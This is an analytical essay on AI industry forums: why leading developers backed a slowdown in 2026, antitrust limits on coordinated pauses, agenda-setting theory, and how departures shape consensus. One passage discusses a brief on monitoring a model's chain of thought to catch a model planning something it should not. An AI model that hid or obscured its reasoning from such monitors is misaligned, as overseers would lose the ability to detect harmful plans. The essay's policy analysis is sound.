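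That figure makes a slowdown by the leaders alone look commercially reckless. Amodei wanted an additional year or two before models reach what he calls critical levels, and the leaders would lose their lead long before then if nobody else slowed down. They would keep it if the slowdown also bound the open-weight developers. If commercial motives explain the leaders' positions, they should support rules covering everyone and avoid restraint on their own. Most of Amodei's programme fits this, although he also promised that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. A coming share sale could encourage or discourage calls for a slowdown, because a company may want to seem responsible but does not usually want to tell investors that its main product could be catastrophic.

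No single cause explains all six positions. The break-ins and the staff explain why the change came in 2026, since neither the closed-model business nor the wish to avoid regulation was new. Commercial interests better explain who joined in. The Forum may have contributed by letting members' staff compare what they knew about the July attack under their information-sharing agreement, but there is no public evidence that it did, and xAI reached the same position without being a member.

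The companies' next steps were also mixed. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because the model had not met its safety standards. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, which is close to what Musk had suggested. But in the same month that Amodei asked for permanent outside evaluators, Anthropic declined to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the decision shows that calling for outside testing does little to commit a company to accepting a particular tester.

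### The critics and the replies

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a post on 13 September quoted by AFP, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Amodei had also asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that the laboratories could coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

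Both objections have merit because companies that agree to slow down together would also be agreeing to compete less. The leaders might write standards that smaller developers couldn't afford to meet. Similar worries underlie three Forum members' plan for a joint standards body. Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the body's funding, which he justifies by saying that large-scale testing needs scarce experts and a great deal of computing power.

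Supporters of a slowdown can answer that the alternative is worse. The staff statement describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. If that is right, only some kind of coordination can work, even if it also suits the leaders. The statement assigned that coordination to governments, which partly meets Gomez's objection. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies, who wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, also partly meet it. They take the danger as seriously as Amodei does but want the government to set mandatory standards, because they don't trust the companies to write their own.

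Gomez has interests too, since Cohere is a smaller competitor of the companies he criticised, and its safety framework received the lowest score of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded. He could still be right about a cartel, as Altman could be about the danger even though OpenAI needs investors. A better test of Ferguson's suspicion would be whether the companies that asked for an exemption still support a slowdown if the government refuses the exemption and runs the slowdown itself.

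## Which questions reach the agenda, which are dropped, and who leaves

The members of the Frontier Model Forum have disagreed in public about open-weight models, state laws and a slowdown, but they have kept publishing documents together, mostly about other subjects. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether and how one can study the questions that a group never takes up.

### Power over what gets discussed

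Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz started the argument with *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Other scholars were measuring power in American cities by looking at who won disputed decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that a group can be just as powerful if it limits the council to questions whose answers cannot hurt it. They imagined a university teacher who resolves to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting, then says nothing when it takes place. He may be afraid of looking disloyal, expect to be in a minority of one, or suspect that the university would shelve his proposal for good. This is a non-decision, and a scholar who counted victories would miss it because the minutes show no dispute or vote.

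A delegate to an AI forum could easily end up in the same position. Suppose she thinks developers should pay for any harm their models do. Lawyers at her company and the others would object strongly, and the meeting is supposed to be about virology tests, so she keeps quiet. Liability never appears in the forum's records, even though nobody threatened her or rejected the idea.

Crenson studied this kind of silence in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, and Gary passed one in 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, whereas U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy. Crenson found little sign that U.S. Steel had fought a law. Its executives would agree that the smoke was terrible and then do nothing, and local politicians,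 who could guess what the company wanted, mostly left the subject alone. Crenson also used interviews with community leaders in 51 American cities. Where the leaders thought industry was powerful, pollution was less likely to become a political issue, even after he allowed for how dirty the air was.

Critics, including Nelson Polsby, replied that an issue may be absent because nobody is interested in it. Many issues never come up in any given city, and a researcher who calls some of them suppressed may only be listing what he wanted the city to discuss. The people of Gary may have known their air was dirty and cared more about their jobs. Steven Lukes defended Crenson in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that people would rather not be poisoned, other things being equal. That is hard to dispute, but in a steel town cleaner air may have put jobs at risk.

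The critics' objection is easier to answer for AI developers, because the companies keep raising the missing questions elsewhere. Meta, for example, is clearly interested in open-weight models. It is harder to show why a question is missing. Crenson could compare two cities that had much the same problem but different employers, and no two AI forums are that alike. The Partnership on AI publishes on a wider range of subjects than the Frontier Model Forum, but the two had different purposes from the start.

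### What the Frontier Model Forum publishes

From mid-2024 to the end of July 2026, the Forum published at least 16 issue briefs (short papers on a single subject) and four longer technical reports. These figures combine the dated list in Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* with the titles in its annual report. Five of the briefs are about biology, and most of the rest are about security, methods of testing models, and safety frameworks. The table lists this work alongside four questions that have divided the members.

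| Question | How members have split | Nearest work by the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Should developers release model weights for anyone to download? | Meta and Microsoft signed a letter defending it; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not | Biosafety thresholds; ways to prevent biological misuse |
| Should development slow down? | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said yes in September 2026; Meta saw no need | Thresholds in safety frameworks |
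| Who should answer for severe harm? | Anthropic cautiously favoured a Californian bill that let the state sue developers; Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it | No title on liability |
| Which safety rules should be compulsory? | Members split over state bills and over the Senate's talks on a federal law | Incident reporting; third-party assessment |

Some of the Frontier Model Forum's papers openly record what its members already did. The Forum describes its July 2024 security brief as a baseline account of how companies protected their models at the time. Its May 2025 biology brief reports that the industry was beginning to agree on a threshold for concern. The companies may have reached that agreement through the Forum's meetings with biosafety specialists, or separately.

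Three briefs from 2026 reveal more about how the members choose their subjects. In January, the Forum published one on whether developers can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Readable reasoning helps developers spot a model that is planning something it shouldn't. Keeping it readable may mean giving up training methods that would make the model cheaper or more capable, so a strict standard could leave every member with more expensive or less capable models. The members took up the question anyway, which slightly supports the socialisation account, though publishing a brief requires almost nothing of them.

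The February brief was about adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model without permission. This is a safety concern because the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation also lets competitors catch up cheaply with companies that sell access to closed models, so those companies have a commercial reason to oppose it. If members were acting out of self-interest, we would expect this question to reach the agenda quickly. It did, while open weights, which raise a similar worry about missing safeguards, did not get a brief of their own.

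The Frontier Model Forum does not avoid public policy altogether. In its May brief, it argues that people confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and that the resulting systems may be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. California had already required large developers to report serious incidents, so the brief is directly relevant to that requirement. But members can agree on how a good reporting system works and still disagree about whether the law should require one.

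### Scope and disagreement

The simplest reason a forum omits a question is that its founders never meant it to cover the subject. The Frontier Model Forum's focus on severe risks and its rule against lobbying explain why it does not cover copyright, and partly explain why it does not cover liability or compulsory rules.

The founders chose those limits, however. American tax law allows a business association of the Forum's type to lobby, but they banned it. They may have wanted governments to trust the Forum's technical work. They may also have preferred to keep their own lobbyists and avoid a joint body that could commit them to a law. Bachrach and Baratz's work on agendas applies here, because a rule about scope can keep topics off many later agendas without anyone having to object to a particular item. Still, a narrow scope has advantages. If six competitors had begun with open weights,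 they might have argued for three years and never published a biology test.

The most plausible explanation for the lack of a Forum brief on open weights is that the six members disagree, and the Forum publishes only what it can say for all of them. The subject is well inside its mission, because anyone who downloads a model can try to strip out its safeguards and ask it about pathogens. Competition law doesn't stop members from publishing an analysis of that danger either. They may have argued about it in private and reached deadlock, which is different from a non-decision, but outsiders can't tell which happened from the list of publications.

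### What competition law forbids

Members have a better excuse for leaving the pace of development off the agenda. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement among developers to hold back their models could look like a restriction on output.

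The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the delay. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, others should also stop work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and adequate precautions are in place. Felstead considers the four versions of their scheme:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure but without any promise. This raises little concern, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
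- The developers sign a contract to have their models tested, tell one another about failures, and pause. A court might well treat this as automatically illegal.
- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. One company's bad result would then stop another company's work, which still resembles a joint restriction on output. But the auditor's independence and the use of objective tests would give the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
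- A law requires everyone to pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The Forum's silence about agreed slowdowns is almost worthless as evidence of its members' attitudes, because lawyers would give the same advice to members who strongly wanted a slowdown and members who strongly opposed one.

But competitors may generally join together to ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition, under a doctrine the Supreme Court developed in two cases in the 1960s. Felstead also lists joint policy communication among what a body like the Forum can help with. The Forum's members could lawfully have published a joint request for a compulsory slowdown. They haven't, because of the ban on lobbying and because Meta, at least, doesn't want a slowdown.

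OpenAI, one of the Forum's founders, had written about giving way to a competitor five years before the Forum existed. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, another careful project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, whereas helping would presumably need the other company's consent and so might become an illegal agreement. The charter is also vague about what would trigger the promise.

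Felstead wants the government to clarify which kinds of cooperation on safety are legal, as Anthropic asked it to in 2024, and surveys possible changes to the law. Federal guidance would only partly help, because state attorneys general and private companies can also sue. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and describe how to structure safety talks until the federal government provides what they regard as real leadership.

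Much of this dispute depends on what the exemption would cover. Companies can already do a good deal without one. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic arranged directly with each other for each to run its own safety tests on the other's public models. American law also applies the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards. An exemption for coordination in general would therefore give companies protection that they may not need and could abuse. One limited to agreed pauses after a failed test would be easier to defend, because the law does obstruct those agreements.

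### Facial recognition at the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI includes campaign groups as well as companies, and more of its disagreements have become public. The clearest case is Access Now's resignation in October 2020. The group wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and wrote in its resignation letter that the partnership's publications could not be reconciled with that position. It blamed a lack of consensus and "radically differing views" among the members.

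In February 2020 the partnership published *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems*, which explains how the technology works and where it is used. This information is useful to legislators, but the paper addresses a question the members could answer together instead of the one that divided them, which was whether anyone should use these systems.

In June 2020, during nationwide protests over a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd, three companies in the partnership restricted their facial recognition businesses within days of one another. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police forces until there was a federal law. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely the following year. These changes went further than anything the partnership had been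 able to recommend, though they fell short of the ban that Access Now wanted.

The companies had views about the question, so lack of interest cannot explain why the partnership never called for a ban. The order of events also suggests that they acted because of public anger rather than the forum. Years of discussion in the partnership may have prepared them to respond quickly, but the protests alone would account for the timing, and sales to the police were probably too small a part of their business for the restraint to cost them much.

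### Risk scores for people awaiting trial

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a broader accusation in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), an article for The Intercept. Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted voluntary principles, and moderate regulation that required technical adjustments without seriously reducing profits, to avoid having harmful technologies restricted or banned. According to Ochigame, the Partnership on AI's policy recommendations consistently fitted the companies' agenda.

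One of Ochigame's examples was pretrial risk assessment, in which courts use statistical tools to estimate whether someone released before trial will miss a hearing or be arrested again. California passed a law in 2018 to replace cash bail with a system based on such scores, though voters rejected it two years later. Critics of the tools distinguished the question of how to make the scores more accurate and less biased from the question of whether a court should lock anyone up because of a score at all. In Ochigame's view, corporate influence pushed the discussion towards accuracy and bias.

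The partnership's own report on these tools, published in April 2019, is the best answer to this. It set out ten requirements for the tools, including on bias, accuracy and transparency, and concluded that existing tools were not ready to help decide whether to jail people. It also recorded that many experts thought nobody could justly be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. So the report did include the harder question. But listing requirements also implies that a tool good enough to meet them would be acceptable, which the strongest critics denied.

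This case is weaker evidence for the self-interest account than it first appears. The partnership's large corporate members did not supply the best-known pretrial tools, so a ban would have done them little direct harm. Ochigame's argument therefore holds only if they feared the precedent, which is plausible but hard to check. Members who honestly disagreed about bail would also have ended up with a list of conditions.

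### When the government changes the agenda

Sometimes the body that runs a forum removes a subject, rather than the members. The American government's AI Safety Institute set up its consortium in 2024 to help it develop ways of testing AI, and more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined. In March 2025, under the Trump administration, members received a new version of the agreement governing their work. Knight (2025) reported in Wired that the institute had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it wanted from members, and now asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The new version also left out an earlier interest in tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin.

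The government removed some awkward questions, though a researcher who compared only the two texts might think the companies had. The removal is therefore almost no evidence of what the companies believed. If a developer kept testing its models for discrimination after the consortium stopped asking, that would be better evidence of its attitude than any testing it did while the government was encouraging the work. For the same reason, some of the members' enthusiasm for such tests before 2025 may have been politeness to the previous administration.

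Companies also influence governments. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. The experts worried mainly about getting no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals and too little on others. They most often mentioned agenda-setting as a way companies gain influence (15 of 17), followed by advocacy (13), the capture of academic research (10), the management of information (9), and the media and the deference that comes with high status (7 each).

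The interviews show that people who follow the subject closely think companies shape the agenda, but they do not measure how often companies succeed. The 17 interviewees were chosen for their expertise and are not a representative sample, and the interviews were about government policy in general, not forums. The history of safety frameworks does suggest how companies could shape an agenda. Developers wrote the first frameworks themselves, promised more at Seoul, and worked out the details at the Frontier Model Forum. By the time legislators in California acted, much of the debate was about what a framework should contain and whether companies should have to follow it. Licensing of developers, which OpenAI and Microsoft had proposed in 2023, had dropped out of the Californian bills.

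### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The clearest recent example of companies choosing an agenda together is a body that began as a plan for something closer to a regulator and did not yet exist in early December 2026. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet the safety of AI models, with advice from the industry. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one.

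Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Nearly every firm that deals in shares with the public has to belong. FINRA can fine or expel a member, and expulsion puts a broker out of that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

The federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, 李 adds that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly objected. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government did anything more.

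The three companies were already in discussions before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. AFP reported that OpenAI confirmed the project three days after the essay. Later that month The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

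The Authority's planned work is more demanding than the Frontier Model Forum's. As 李 describes it, the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, although the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

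The Authority would lack FINRA's main strengths. A developer could stay out and still sell its models, and no public agency would review the Authority's rules. Stan notes that its enforcement powers remained unclear. Without compulsory membership, it would have about as little power over a company that ignored its rules as the chemical industry's early programme had.

Its membership was also undecided, but the first evaluations were not expected to cover Meta or many of the developers that release open models. These companies could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would set that threshold, a decision that matters at least as much as any safety test because it determines which companies have to pay for testing and which can call themselves frontier developers. Some in the industry feared that open-model developers would have little say in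 standards that might eventually bind them.

Self-interest explains much of this. The three companies that want the Authority also sell closed models, and all three agreed in September that development should slow down. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders objected to the federal version, had also opposed a slowdown. The founders don't have to persuade anyone because they are starting with companies that already agree. They can also write stricter rules than all six members of the Frontier Model Forum could have accepted, which is the advantage Downs and colleagues saw in small agreements.

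The theory that companies regulate themselves to forestall a law fits the evidence less well, at least in its simplest form. The three first asked for a body with federal oversight, then carried on after the White House had stepped back and the threat of regulation from it was weaker. Congress may have posed a threat instead, since senators were preparing a safety bill that same month. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined binding legislation with compulsory testing and limits on speed, which is an odd thing to ask for if the Authority's purpose is to prevent a law.

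One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for a different reason. They told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation. The three companies had not announced a launch by early December, so there was nothing to judge yet.

Meanwhile, the White House accord, which Meta and Nvidia did sign, was moving faster. After meeting with officials in early December, its six signatories accepted the 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor and agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by then. Unless the Authority opens very soon, the companies will have hired their auditors before anyone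 can accredit them.

### What a leaver can and cannot know

Forums rarely publish their internal debates, so people who resign are among the few who can describe them. Access Now left the Partnership on AI (PAI) after about a year, and wrote in its resignation letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies".

Access Now complained that companies did not consult civil society systematically and that campaign groups had a shrinking role in the partnership. As one of those groups, it was well placed to observe both. It was less able to judge whether the companies' attitudes had changed, because it met their representatives, not the executives who decided what to sell, and could not know what those executives would have thought without the partnership. A year is also a short time for a group to change anybody's mind.

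The letter is still weak evidence that the forum had no effect on companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign group leaving a forum would write such a sentence 80% of the time if the forum had no effect on companies, and 50% of the time if it had a modest effect that was hard to see from the meetings. The letter would then move even odds to 1.6 to 1 in favour of no effect. The second figure is high because a group that leaves in frustration has probably seen little progress, even if the companies were changing internally. Access Now does not sound bitter, however. It thanked the partnership and said it had learned from its conversations there, which suggests that if taking part changed anyone's beliefs, the campaigners were among those who changed their minds.

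The Global Network Initiative, founded in 2008, shows how much a forum's members may not learn from one another. It brings together technology companies, human-rights groups, investors and academics to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression from governments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that had been a member from the start, resigned in October 2013. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed that summer how extensively the National Security Agency obtained data from internet companies. The law had barred the companies from telling their partners in the initiative about it. The EFF said it could no longer sign joint statements when the companies could not speak freely about such programmes.

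The EFF therefore sat in the same forum as the companies for five years without learning something central to the forum's purpose, and it found out from a leak. A developer's representative may be similarly barred from discussing a security breach or a model's military uses. This limits the value of favourable testimony from members as much as that of criticism from people who leave.

The New York University Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left the initiative in 2016, after pressing it to set clearer standards for judging the companies and to rely less on their money. The center's complaint was about the forum's design, which any member can observe, so it needs less interpretation than a claim about attitudes. But it also reveals less about attitudes, since whether a company comes to care about privacy may not depend on how well the forum is designed.

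Companies leave too, and their reasons may have nothing to do with the meetings. Baidu, the search company, joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 as its first Chinese member and left in 2020. Wired's report, *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, linked the departure to worsening relations between the two countries. If politics was the reason, the departure doesn't show whether the partnership had influenced Baidu. It did narrow the range of views in the partnership about what governments may do with AI.

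### How departures make agreement easier

When critics resign, the members who remain find it easier to agree. In an invented example, a forum that needs unanimous agreement has six members. Five are developers, who would let outsiders test their models for 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 days. The sixth is a campaign group that wants 90 days and will not accept fewer than 45. The least willing developer will not go above 10, so the forum cannot adopt any rule. Then the campaign group resigns. At their next meeting the five developers agree on 10 days, and the forum announces unanimous support for outside testing. Outsiders see years of deadlock give way to consensus, although no member has changed its preference. The average preference falls from 50 days to 42 because the campaign group is no longer counted.

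A member's departure can also make a forum's rule stricter. If the 10-day developer had left the original five, the other four could have agreed on 20 days without anyone changing their mind, but the company that most needed the stricter rule would have been outside the forum. The Standards Authority could produce much the same result by starting without Meta.

The members who leave a forum are often the ones it most needs. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, those who care most about quality may leave first, which removes the people most likely to complain effectively. After Access Now left, the Partnership on AI had one fewer member that would propose a ban on facial recognition, so the proposal could disappear without being voted down. A researcher who read the minutes from 2021 might find no dispute about a ban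 and conclude that the members were content.

Researchers can distinguish changes in members' views from changes in membership by following the same members over time and reporting separately on those that joined or left. If the four developers that remain after a resignation each accept more testing than they did two years earlier, the departure cannot explain the increase. The forum's published statements will not show whether individual members changed, because they record only what all the remaining members were prepared to sign.

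Under its present rules, the Frontier Model Forum admits only companies, not campaign groups, so a resignation like Access Now's could not happen there.
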